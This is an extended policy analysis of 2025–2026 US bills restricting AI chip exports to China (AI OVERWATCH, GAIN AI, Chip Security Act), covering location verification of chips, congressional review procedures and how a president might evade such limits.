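At least 30 days before approving a licence, the under secretary in charge of BIS would have to send a copy of the application to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. It would list the number and type of chips, the end user and the licence conditions. The under secretary would also have to include an assessment of how the sale would affect American leadership in AI, and any alternative assessment from the Director of National Intelligence.

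The under secretary would have to certify, with supporting analysis, that:

- enforceable safeguards ensure that the end user has not supported and will not support the country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly
- the sale will not reduce the supply of chips to American buyers, and there are enough components, such as high-bandwidth memory, to meet all American demand
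- the sale will not harm the US advantage over the buyer's country in total installed computing power

An official would struggle to sign any of these certifications honestly for a large sale to China. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, China shares technology between civilian companies and the armed forces, so it is hard to guarantee that a cloud company will never help the military indirectly. Almost any shipment of AI chips to China also narrows the gap in computing power, at least slightly. If read strictly, the certification requirements would come close to banning sales of H200-class chips. But the under secretary decides whether the conditions are met, and the bill does not provide for court review of that decision.

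At present, Congress may not learn about a licence until long after BIS has approved it. Mast used a power under ECRA to release licensing records in November 2026, but they covered approvals only up to May. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved about a quarter of them. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the US Department of War has designated as Chinese military companies. The committee also found that some of Nvidia's applications relied on possible fronts for chip smuggling. Under H.R. 6875, members would have seen the buyers' names a month before approval.

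### The joint resolution

H.R. 6875 would stop BIS from issuing a licence if Congress enacted a joint resolution of disapproval within 30 days of receiving the certifications. The president can veto such a resolution, so it would normally need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to succeed.

The bill borrows the Senate's procedure for these resolutions from a 1976 law on arms sales. If a committee has not acted on a resolution after ten days, a supporter can ask the full Senate to take it up. The Senate then debates it for at most ten hours and decides by simple majority, so opponents cannot block it with a filibuster, which usually takes 60 votes to end. The House procedure is weaker because a resolution would get priority on the floor only after the responsible committee had reported it. A committee chairman who supported the sale could therefore refuse to bring it to a vote.

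Congress also has less than 30 days to pass the resolution, because it must become law within that period. The Constitution gives a president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a measure. Both chambers would therefore have to pass the resolution by about the eighteenth day, and then override a veto almost immediately. Congress could still pass an ordinary law against a sale later, but without the special procedure, and some of the chips might have arrived by then.

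In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* presented the bill as an extension of the review of arms sales that Congress has had since 1976. The formal procedures are similar, but the bill would not create an equivalent of the informal holds on arms sales. The Commerce Department might start consulting members before sending formal notice, but the bill would not require it to.

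### Cancelled licences and a freeze

H.R. 6875 would immediately terminate every existing licence to send covered chips to buyers from countries of concern. An exporter that had shipped only part of an order would need a new licence to ship the rest. This clause mattered more in the spring, when BIS was approving H200 sales, than it does now that Nvidia has stopped those sales.

BIS would then have to deny every new application until 14 days after the administration delivered its national security strategy. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so the length of the freeze would depend on the administration. It could deliver a thin document within days if it wanted to resume sales, or take much longer if the president preferred to withhold chips while negotiating with Beijing, and blame the law for the delay.

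The strategy could embarrass supporters of chip sales because it must include the Director of National Intelligence's judgment on whether China would do less to make its own AI chips if it could buy American ones. If intelligence officials rejected the administration's theory that sales keep China dependent on American technology, the committees would receive that judgment in writing before the first new licence.

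### How the bill changed

H.R. 6875 did not permanently ban any chip, so once the freeze ended, BIS could have licensed Blackwell-class chips by the same route as the H200. But in January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee added what Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) called a two-year ban on Blackwell sales to China.

Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren followed in April with the Senate version, S. 4456 (U.S. Congress, *AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026). It divides AI chips into two tiers and defines "restricted" chips as those with a TPP of at least 21,000, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 21. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, describes these chips as Blackwell-class. BIS would have to deny every licence to export them to countries of concern. The H200 meets neither definition, because its TPP is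 below 21,000 and its density is about 19, so it could still be exported after certification and a 30-day wait.

S. 4456 also restricts any chip that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 and has a TPP of 4,800 or more, or that meets one of the two lower density tests in the House bill. This clause would stop Nvidia from repeating its H20 approach with a new chip with a TPP just under 21,000, and would keep China's legal purchases tied to an ageing generation of hardware.

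The Senate bill also dropped the requirement to certify that components are sufficient to meet all American demand, but it added a certification that the US government has no information suggesting that the end user supports the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern. That certification would be hard to make for Alibaba or Tencent while the Department of War lists them as military companies. The waiting period would double to 60 days for papers that arrived between 10 July and 7 September, a period that usually includes a congressional recess. However, S. 4456 does not provide for a joint resolution, so Congress would gain time to object but no special procedure for blocking a sale.

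Mast adopted the two tiers in the U.S. Congress' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a new text he offered for the House defence bill in June. He kept the joint resolution but left out the 1976 procedure, so Senate opponents could filibuster a resolution until the 30 days ran out. That would make this version much weaker than the original.

In July, Banks and Warren's measure entered the Senate manager's amendment in a revised form. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) describes an 18-month ban on the most advanced chips. Before licensing less advanced ones, Commerce would have to certify that the sale would not:

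- undermine US supply or divert factory capacity
- violate existing controls on end users and uses
- help unauthorised parties to use the chips remotely

The end-use certification appears much weaker than the one in the April bill. BIS approved sales to Alibaba and Tencent under existing controls, so it could presumably certify that similar sales comply with them. Banks's summary also does not mention cancelling existing licences or the freeze.

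| Version | Blackwell-class chips | H200-class chips | Congress's means of blocking a licence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 6875 as introduced, December 2025 | Same treatment as the H200 | Certifications and a 30-day wait | Joint resolution with a fast Senate procedure | House committee replaced it in January |
| House committee substitute, January 2026 | Ban of at least two years | Review modelled on arms sales | Power to block exports | Committee approved it |
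| S. 4456, April 2026 | Ban with no end date | More certifications; a wait of 30 days, or 60 in summer | None beyond ordinary legislation | Senate manager's amendment revised it |
| Mast's amendment, June 2026 | Same as S. 4456 | Same as S. 4456 | Joint resolution without the fast procedure | Mast offered it for the House defence bill |
| Senate defence bill, July 2026 | 18-month ban | Certifications on supply, end use and remote access | None in Banks's summary | Wicker put it in the manager's amendment |
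| Compromise, December 2026 | Ban of at least 18 months | 30-day review | A 30-day window to block licences | **Current**; neither chamber had voted by 5 December |

The compromise is the current version, but reports of it leave important points unclear, including how Congress would block a licence. Faisal describes a 30-day window in which Congress could do so. That could mean a fast-track joint resolution, as in H.R. 6875, or just time to pass an ordinary bill. With the fast-track procedure, opponents of a sale could at least force a Senate vote.

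The length of the Blackwell ban is also uncertain. In the April and June texts the ban has no end date, but BIS may change the definition of a restricted chip 24 months after the administration delivers its strategy, provided that the change does not harm national security, the Operating Committee approves it and the administration consults Congress. That clause may be the origin of the "two-year ban", and the negotiators may have shortened 24 months to 18. If so, the ban would not expire by itself, and the 18 months would start when the administration delivers the strategy, not when the law is enacted. A president who wanted to sell Blackwell chips to China would then have to deliver the strategy early and later win the committee's vote, whereas if the compromise has a true expiry date, the president would only have to wait.

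### An application for 50,000 chips

Suppose Nvidia applies to send 50,000 H200-class chips to a Chinese cloud company. Even if this were its only Chinese order, the volume cap in the January 2026 rule would require Nvidia to ship at least 100,000 such chips to American buyers.

Under the 1995 executive order, BIS has nine days to refer the application to the other departments, which then have 30 days to review it. If the departments disagree, the process can run to day 90, by which time the dispute must be resolved or referred to the president. BIS can pause the clock to ask the exporter for information, and it can also move faster. The table compares the current timetable with the one under H.R. 6875, assuming that each stage before approval takes the maximum time allowed and that BIS sends the papers to Congress only when the departments have finished.

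| Day | Present rules | H.R. 6875 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | BIS registers the application | BIS registers it, or must deny it if the freeze is still in force |
| 9 | BIS refers it to Defense, State and Energy | Same |
| 39 | If no department objects, BIS can issue the licence | BIS sends the application and certifications to Congress; a senator introduces a resolution |
| 40 onwards | Nvidia can ship after a US laboratory has tested a sample | Nvidia must wait |
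| 49 | | Supporters can try to force the resolution out of committee in the Senate |
| 57 | | Both chambers need to have passed the resolution by about now |
| 69 | | BIS can issue the licence unless the resolution has become law |
| 90 | Deadline for resolving a dispute or sending it to the president | After a full dispute, the wait in Congress would run to day 120 |

H.R. 6875 might add little delay in practice, because it requires 30 days' notice before approval but does not require the departments to finish their review first. If BIS and the departments agreed on the conditions and certifications early, the notice period could overlap with the review.

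Under S. 4456 or Mast's June amendment, the buyer's identity would matter more than the timing. If the cloud company was on the Department of War's list, the under secretary could not honestly certify that the government had no information linking the company to the military, so the application should fail before the 30 days began. If the company had no known military links, the same application could be approved on day 69, or on day 99 if the papers went to Congress in midsummer.

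Under the later versions of the bill, BIS would have to deny an application to sell 50,000 Blackwell-class chips to China, whatever the president had promised.

### Bans, delays and reports in a negotiation

The Blackwell ban would limit a US negotiator most. While it lasted, the most the president could offer on Blackwell chips would be to ask Congress to change the law. The ban on general licences would affect how the US delivers a concession more than whether it can make one. The president could agree to let China buy a million H200-class chips, but each buyer would still need a licence, and any of those applications could fail.

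Under the 30-day wait, the president could offer H200-class chips at a summit but not deliver newly licensed ones there. China would probably hold back part of its own concession until the licences were issued. That is manageable for a deal in stages, such as minerals for chips over several months. It would be a larger problem in a crisis if the president wanted to reward a Chinese concession within days, as happened with the design-software letters in 2025. The freeze would also delay sales, but the president could end it by delivering the strategy.

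The application papers and the strategy would only inform Congress. They could still make a concession politically harder, because members would know which Chinese companies stood to benefit and could object in public while the deal was fragile. It is less clear whether the certifications would constrain sales, because a careful under secretary would treat them as conditions that a sale must meet, but one under pressure from the White House might sign them as a formality.

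### The SAFE Chips Act

Senators Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the SAFE Chips Act in December 2025, days before Trump approved H200 sales. For 30 months, the bill would have required the Commerce Department to deny licences to sell China, Russia, Iran or North Korea any chip more advanced than those they could already buy. After that, Commerce would have had to brief Congress a month before loosening the rules.

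This design is simpler and stricter than AI OVERWATCH. It would have ruled out the H200 as well as Blackwell, without asking members to review licences one by one. The SAFE Chips Act has not become law and is not among the three bills in the defence package. In April 2026 Ricketts, who helped write the Act, co-sponsored Banks's weaker bill, which would still allow BIS to license the H200.

### Remote access

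US export controls traditionally apply when goods, software or technical information move to another country or user. A Chinese AI company that rents computing power from a data centre in Malaysia receives no chips, so it can train models on hardware it could not legally import. H.R. 6875 would require a licence if the Chinese company bought the chips for its own foreign data centre, but not if it rented them from a company with no Chinese parent.

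The Remote Access Security Act, introduced by the New York Republican Mike Lawler, would add remote use to the activities that BIS may control under ECRA. The House passed it by 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it has not become law. The Act would not require BIS to use this authority, so it would give a president more power over China's access to computing, and potentially another restriction to bargain with.

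BIS restricted remote access without the Act. Its November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule controls the data centre's chips, so BIS does not need to treat renting them out as an export. The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS could suspend it as easily as it suspended the affiliates rule.

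Dave McCormick's addition to the December compromise would put language on remote access into statute. If that language orders BIS to restrict Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres, a president could not trade the whole restriction away. If it only confirms that BIS may act, or requires a certificate about remote users before a chip sale, a president could still trade away the November rule.

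## What would the export-priority and chip security bills require?

The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban some chip sales and delay others. Congress has also considered two bills that would allow sales under certain conditions. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones, and the Chip Security Act would require checks on where exported chips end up.

### Putting American buyers first

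The GAIN AI Act would have amended the Export Control Reform Act to require exporters applying for a licence to submit a "Certification of Priority for United States Customers", as Baker Botts' *“America First” for AI Chips* explains. An exporter would have had to fill its outstanding American orders and could not have offered foreign buyers better prices than American ones, according to Briefly's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*. Without the price condition, an exporter could have cleared its American backlog by quoting prices that American buyers would refuse.

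After negotiators dropped GAIN AI, a similar test appeared in the H200 rule and in AI OVERWATCH. The H200 rule requires the exporter to certify that the test is met, while AI OVERWATCH would require the head of BIS to do so. The exporter has more reason to read the test strictly, because it risks penalties for a false certification, whereas an official mainly risks a dispute with Congress.

Suppose a company can make 1 million units of a new chip in its first year and sells only to the US and China. The table shows how many chips China could buy at different levels of American demand.

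| | Chips are scarce | Chips are plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| American orders | 1.2 million | 600,000 |
| Chips left after American orders | 0 | 400,000 |
| Half of American shipments (the H200 rule's cap) | 500,000 | 300,000 |
| Most that China could buy under GAIN AI's test | 0 | 400,000 |
| Most that China could buy under the H200 rule's tests | 0 | 300,000 |

The priority test stops all sales to China when chips are scarce, but when they are plentiful, only the volume cap limits China's purchases.

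The test can also stop restricting exports of an older chip during a general chip shortage. If American buyers have moved on to Blackwell, none may be waiting for the H200, and a seller could truthfully certify that it had filled every American order. The H200 rule's clause against diverting factory capacity partly closes this gap, because the production lines and memory used for an H200 could often be used for a newer chip instead.

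A priority test would make it hard for a president to promise China a set quantity of chips. The president could approve every licence and still fail to deliver if American demand rose. Large American cloud companies could also shrink China's share, deliberately or not, by ordering more. Beijing would probably give such a promise little weight, since a president who regretted it could blame American orders for the failure to deliver. If supply exceeded American demand, however, the test would leave the president free to offer as many chips as the chipmaker wanted to sell.

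### What the Chip Security Act asks for

Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May of that year. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsored the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Both bills set a 180-day deadline for location checks. The U.S. Congress amendments include a much looser text that Huizenga offered for the House defence bill in June 2026.

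| | Cotton's bill, May 2025 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first checks | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Accepted methods | Location verification | Site audits, attestations by reliable companies, signals to known servers, or another method that Commerce accepts |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Licence holders must report credible information promptly | Commerce may require reports |
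| Further studies | Due within one year; Commerce must require any added measures it finds appropriate | Due within two years; Commerce may require added measures |
| Waiver | None | Commerce may waive any requirement after 30 days' notice to Congress |

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) points out that the House committee's version of March 2026 still made the reporting rule mandatory. The June amendment also requires checks only "to the extent consistent with" recommendations that Commerce itself would make 210 days after enactment. If Commerce disliked tracking, it could therefore recommend little more than yearly attestations. If the law took effect in December 2026, the first checks would be due in December 2027, and stronger ones might not arrive until late 2030.

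Both versions apply to exports to every foreign country, because smugglers usually move chips through third countries. Neither covers chips already abroad unless someone exports or transfers them again.

The two texts differ on chips that the US has legally sold to China. Cotton's bill would require a report if a chip left the location or user named in its licence. Huizenga's amendment covers chips "illegally diverted to destinations of concern", a group that includes China. It is unclear whether the amendment would cover a licensed H200 that Alibaba passed to a military laboratory, since the chip was already in China. The unpublished compromise may settle this.

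### How location verification works

Satellite positioning is a poor way to track AI chips. Its signals are easy to fake and often can't get through data centre walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. The main alternative uses "landmark" servers at known locations. A server sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long this takes.

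No signal travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to reply limits how far away it can be. If the round trip takes *t* seconds and light travels at *c* kilometres per second, the chip is at most *ct*/2 kilometres away. Suppose an exporter sells a chip to a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. If the chip replies to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is within 300 km of the server. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds, and longer in practice because light travels about a third slower in optical fibre.

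A quick answer proves that the chip is close to the server, but a slow one could be due to distance, congestion or an indirect route. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away but not closer, unless they extract its key and put it in another machine near the server. Precision depends on the number of servers. Estimates for a global network range from 39 to 500, according to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), which warns that smugglers could place chips where the system cannot tell two countries apart. Northern Vietnam might be such a place.

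The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University compared signal timing with inspections in person, by mail and by video, inventory software, and other kinds of geolocation. It required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only signal timing and in-person inspections met these requirements. The team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and in all of them signal timing detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as in-person inspections did.

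Inspections can also miss smuggling that timing checks would catch. US prosecutors allege that men linked to the server maker Super Micro shipped machines to China and showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial numbers, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Rehman objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" inspections, which would let a smuggler return chips to the site before a scheduled visit.

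Signal timing cannot locate a chip in a warehouse or shipping container, because the chip cannot respond, and a chip that stops responding may have been smuggled, broken or merely disconnected. It also does not show who is using the chip or for what. A Chinese company could rent the chip in Johor and train a model on it without triggering an alert. Avellar and Grunewald propose checking users and uses separately, through corporate records and audits of cloud providers, but they rate these methods as less effective than signal timing.

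Even a clear result from a location check only gives investigators a lead. *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 CSET report, concludes that location checks would help enforcement but have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. The checks could still have a large effect on smuggling. Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. BIS can investigate only a small share of smuggling on that scale, so better leads would be useful even if some were false alarms.

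### Cost and feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill and once designed chips, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In November, Nvidia decided to require tracking software from foreign cloud customers, which makes the association's objection much weaker.

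Cost estimates have risen since 2024, when the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that a software-only system would cost under $1 million for several years (IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*). CSET expects a "feasible but non-trivial cost". The difference may come partly from the design, since CSET prefers to build the check into firmware, the low-level code that runs a chip. A firmware check is harder to tamper with than ordinary software and, unlike a hardware change, can cover chips that companies have already sold.

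Hoefer argues in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage and a Risk* that tracking would burden trusted American firms and that better vetting of customers and resellers would do more. Huizenga's amendment partly addresses the burden by letting an American company attest that its chips are accounted for. Vetting also works at a different stage from tracking, and it cannot detect a buyer who resells chips after passing the check.

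### Security and Chinese complaints of back doors

R Street, which favours free markets, makes a more technical objection. The signing keys sit in a secure enclave, a part of the chip isolated from the rest of the computer, and R Street argues that connecting the enclave to a tracking network would give hackers a way in. Hackers could also attack the landmark servers. But Nvidia's recent chips can already prove the state of their firmware to a remote service, according to *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on a rival tracking design. A location check would extend that exchange, so the added risk may be modest. The servers are a new target, but taking them offline would stop only the location checks, and the chips would keep working.

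China objected to chip tracking before any law required it. In July 2025, soon after the US agreed to allow H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20 and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches for disabling them remotely.

The bill's history gives Beijing some reason for suspicion. Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster's original plan would have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up. Cotton's bill orders a study of "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. Under Huizenga's amendment, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a set area. But the amendment does not forbid Commerce from requiring these features under its general powers, which another clause preserves.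 A flat ban on kill switches would better address foreign buyers' concerns.

It might not satisfy Beijing, which also has a commercial reason to discourage the use of American chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concludes that H200 sales do not appear to alter China's push to build its own industry. Buyers in the Gulf or Southeast Asia have fewer alternatives and may accept tracking if it brings faster licences. Both versions of the bill encourage this exchange by asking Commerce to recommend looser controls for chips with security features.

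### Location checks in a bargain with China

Location checks, unlike a priority test, would not reduce the number of chips a president could offer China, and they could make some offers easier to defend at home. The US could sell chips for use at named data centres, deliver them in batches, and withhold the next batch if any chips left those sites. The threat to withhold chips would work only while China wanted more of them from the US, so it would weaken as Chinese chip factories improved.

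To revoke a completed sale, the US would need a way to stop the chips from working. *5G CATS* proposes adding a hardware component that takes action against a chip outside its authorised region. Huizenga's amendment does not direct Commerce to require anything like this, and China probably wouldn't buy chips that Washington could switch off.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the same checks could help monitor future international agreements on AI. If inspectors knew that chips remained at a declared site, they would know where to look, but they would still need other evidence of what the chips were doing. China would also have to allow trusted landmark servers on its territory, because a server in South Korea or Mongolia could not precisely locate a chip in central China.

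## Could a president get round such a law?

A president who disliked a statutory limit on chip exports could ask Congress to repeal it, which would take 218 votes in a full House and usually 60 in the Senate to end a filibuster. Evading the limit may be easier. Some ways of doing so depend on how Congress drafts the law, but a president can try others, such as refusing to enforce it, with almost any statute.

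### Vetoing the law itself

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, so absences lower the number of votes needed. If every member votes, an override needs 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators, so 146 representatives or 34 senators can sustain a veto. A party with bare majorities of 218 and 51 would need 72 representatives and 16 senators from the other side.

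The defence bill usually has enough support to override a veto. When Trump vetoed it in December 2020, the House overrode him by 322 to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13. Few of those members would have defied him over a separate chip bill, so the sponsors want their measures included in the defence bill.

Trump could block the defence bill with a pocket veto if it reached the White House after about 22 December 2026. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so it would have adjourned before his ten days to decide ran out, and the bill would die if he left it unsigned. The new Congress, with Democrats in charge, would then have to pass it again.

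### INS v. Chadha

Congress once had an easier way to block arms sales. A 1974 law let it stop a sale by concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in both chambers but does not go to the president. Many other laws gave a similar power to both chambers together or to just one.

The Supreme Court ended this practice in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and immigration officials had suspended his deportation under a law that let either chamber reverse such decisions. The House voted to deport him. The Court ruled that a vote which changes someone's legal rights is an act of legislation, so it must pass both chambers and go to the president for signature or veto. Weeks later it applied the same principle to vetoes by two chambers. As the Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2022) explains, Congress responded in 1986 by amending the arms-sales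 law to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. (The service is Congress's own nonpartisan research staff.)

The change made it far harder to block a sale. In 1981 the House voted 301 to 111 against selling radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia, but the resolution failed in the Senate by 48 to 52. Under the old rule, opponents could have stopped the sale if three senators had changed sides, whereas under the present one they would have needed 19 more Senate votes to override a veto.

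Under *Chadha*, Congress can still require a report and a waiting period, or ban exports until it passes a law approving them. But a clause that let a committee, or even both chambers, cancel a chip licence without involving the president would be void. Congress can block a licence only by enacting a law, whatever form the 30-day review takes in the December compromise.

### The record on arms sales

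Members of Congress introduced 171 concurrent and 127 joint resolutions against arms sales between 1974 and December 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2024). None permanently blocked a sale. One became law in 1985, after the Senate passed it 97 to 1. It led President Reagan to postpone a sale to Jordan until at least early 1986. Presidents vetoed five others, and the Senate sustained every veto.

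| Year | Subject | Senate passage | House passage | Senate override vote | Votes short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Missiles for Saudi Arabia | 73–22 | 356–62, on a companion resolution | 66–34 | 1 |
| 1989 | FS-X fighter project with Japan | Voice vote | 241–168 | 66–34 | 1 |
| 2019 | Making guided bombs with Saudi Arabia | 53–45 | 238–190 | 45–40 | 12 |
| 2019 | Missile and bomb support for the United Arab Emirates | 51–45 | 238–190 | 45–39 | 11 |
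| 2019 | Bomb fuses for Saudi Arabia | 53–45 | 237–190 | 46–41 | 12 |

The 1986 case shows how a president can save a sale by making a concession. On the day of his veto, Reagan removed the most controversial weapons, Stinger anti-aircraft missiles, from the package. Support for blocking the sale then fell from 73 senators to 66, so the override failed and Saudi Arabia got the other missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2024), strong opposition has affected the timing and contents of some sales and may have stopped presidents from proposing others.

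A sale can also fall through after a resolution against it fails. In 2016 the Senate voted 71 to 24 to set aside a resolution against selling F-16 fighters to Pakistan. But members of Congress objected to paying for the jets with US military aid, so the State Department told Pakistan to use its own money, and the offer expired. Congress can't stop chip sales this way because Chinese companies pay for the chips themselves.

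Congress can also pass an ordinary law to block an arms sale at any time before delivery, which may be years away for fighter aircraft but only days away for chips in stock. In July 2018, the Trump administration lifted a ban on supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, while a Senate measure to restore the ban was pending.

### Rusal and the Russia sanctions law

In 2017 Congress feared that Trump would lift sanctions on Russia, so it passed a law requiring him to report to Congress first. The House passed it 419 to 3 and the Senate 98 to 2. The text in PolicyRisk's *Congressional review of certain actions relating to sanctions* (2026) sets a 30-day wait, or 60 days for reports sent between 10 July and 7 September. The Senate's April draft of AI OVERWATCH uses the same summer dates.

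The 2017 law gives Congress more time than H.R. 6875 would. If both chambers pass a resolution of disapproval, the president must wait 12 days from its passage before acting. A veto adds another 10 days, during which Congress can override it. Under H.R. 6875, Congress would have to override a veto within the original 30 days.

But the 2017 law limits Senate debate on a veto but not on the resolution itself. This mattered in January 2019, when the Treasury moved to lift sanctions on Rusal, Russia's largest aluminium producer, and related companies. Eleven Republicans joined the Democrats in voting to end debate on a resolution against the move, but the 57–42 vote fell short of the 60 votes required, according to The Moscow Times' *Senate Backs End to Sanctions on Firms Tied to Deripaska* (2019). The next day, the House voted 362–53 to keep the sanctions, but Jalonick (2019), in *House votes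 overwhelmingly to maintain Russian sanctions*, called that vote symbolic because the Senate had already failed to act.

If the ten-hour debate limit for arms sales had applied, those 57 senators could have passed the resolution. Trump would then have had to veto it publicly. But with 99 senators voting, its supporters would have been nine votes short of overriding him, so the sanctions would probably still have ended.

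The Treasury justified sanctions relief by saying that Oleg Deripaska, Rusal's main owner, would cut his holding from 70% to 45%. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Russia Sanctions Test in the U.S. Senate* disputes that this would end his control, since some shares would go to relatives or his own foundation and others to a sanctioned state bank. It gives more weight to the argument that the sanctions were causing economic disruption. Aluminium prices had jumped 20% soon after the sanctions began, and European governments lobbied Congress for relief. Blocking an H200 sale would not cause a similar shock and might leave more chips for American buyers, so opponents of the sale could find it easier to stay united. Even so, the Rusal vote shows that near-unanimous support for a review law does not guarantee enough votes to use it.

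### Waivers

The arms-sales law also lets the president skip the waiting period by stating that "an emergency exists" that makes an immediate sale necessary for national security, and giving a detailed justification. In May 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo used this emergency clause for 22 transfers to Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The State Department's inspector general later found that he had followed the required procedure, and noted that the law does not define an emergency.

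Presidents of both parties have used the clause since. The 2026 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* lists Biden administration waivers for Ukraine and Israel, a Trump waiver for Israel in February 2025, and waivers for four Middle Eastern countries in March 2026. That May, the administration cleared another $8.6 billion of sales to Israel, Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates. Breaking Defense's *US clears $8.6 billion arms sales to Middle East countries* (2026) reported that all the notices used similar wording about an emergency. The claim of urgency was plausible, because the ceasefire in the Iran war was fragile at the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Approves Nearly $9 Billion in Weapons Sales to Mideast States* (2026). But the clause lets the administration decide for itself whether an emergency exists.

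H.R. 6875 copied much of the arms-sales procedure but left out the emergency waiver. If the compromise text also omits it, a president could not end the wait by declaring that a deal with China was urgent. The MATCH Act does have a limited waiver.

### Certifications and definitions

A president who cannot waive AI OVERWATCH's conditions can press the head of BIS, whom the president can dismiss, to certify that a sale meets them. An official who knowingly lied to Congress would risk prosecution, but a prediction that a sale "will not adversely impact" the US lead is hard to prove false. The Rusal deal shows how this can work, because Deripaska's shareholding did fall, even if he kept his influence.

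Congress can make certifications harder to stretch by tying them to public facts, such as the War Department's list of military companies.

Definitions that use numbers are harder to get round. The published text of H.R. 6875 requires TPP to be calculated by the method in effect on 15 December 2025, so BIS could not lower a chip's score by changing the formula.

The exemption for chips not "designed or marketed" for data centres is easier to exploit. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a TPP of about 5,300, above the bill's main threshold of 4,800. BIS restricts its export to China, but under H.R. 6875 a president could lift that restriction without congressional review. Chinese workshops have rebuilt such cards for AI servers, although the cards lack the fast links between chips that large training runs need. The exemption could therefore let China buy a lot of computing power, though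 in a less useful form than Blackwell data-centre chips.

### Signing statements

Presidents often sign a bill but issue a statement saying that parts of it are unconstitutional. The statement does not change the law, but it tells officials how the president wants them to read it.

Trump issued a signing statement for the 2017 Russia law. He objected that the extra waiting periods conflicted with *Chadha*, because the two chambers could vote to prolong a restriction on him without his signature. He still expected to honour the waiting periods, and the Treasury reported the Rusal decision to Congress before lifting the sanctions.

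A similar objection to a chip ban would have a weak legal basis. Congress's power over foreign commerce supports the ban, and in *Youngstown* (1952) the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. In 2015 the Court let a president disregard a statute on foreign affairs, but that case concerned the recognition of foreign governments, which the Court held to be the president's power alone and which is quite different from licensing exports. The objection could still matter if the Justice Department used it as a reason not to enforce the ban.

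### The TikTok law

The best recent test of non-enforcement is the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell its US business. Congress passed it in April 2024 as part of a foreign-aid package, by votes of 360 to 58 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate. ByteDance had until 19 January 2025 to sell. After that, companies that distributed or hosted the app, such as Apple, Google and Oracle, would face penalties of up to $5,000 per user. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a sale was well advanced and that binding agreements were in place. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline.

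No sale was close enough to meet those conditions. On 20 January, his first day back in office, Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. He issued four more such orders in 2025. A deal closed on 22 January 2026, just over a year late. It left ByteDance with 19.9% of the new company, under the law's 20% limit.

During that year TikTok became part of the talks with China. Beijing's approval mattered because China controls exports of the kind of algorithm TikTok uses to select videos. Trump suggested in the spring that he might cut tariffs in return for approval, and in September, at trade talks in Madrid, American and Chinese negotiators announced a framework for the sale. The president could bargain over the statutory deadline because he had not enforced it.

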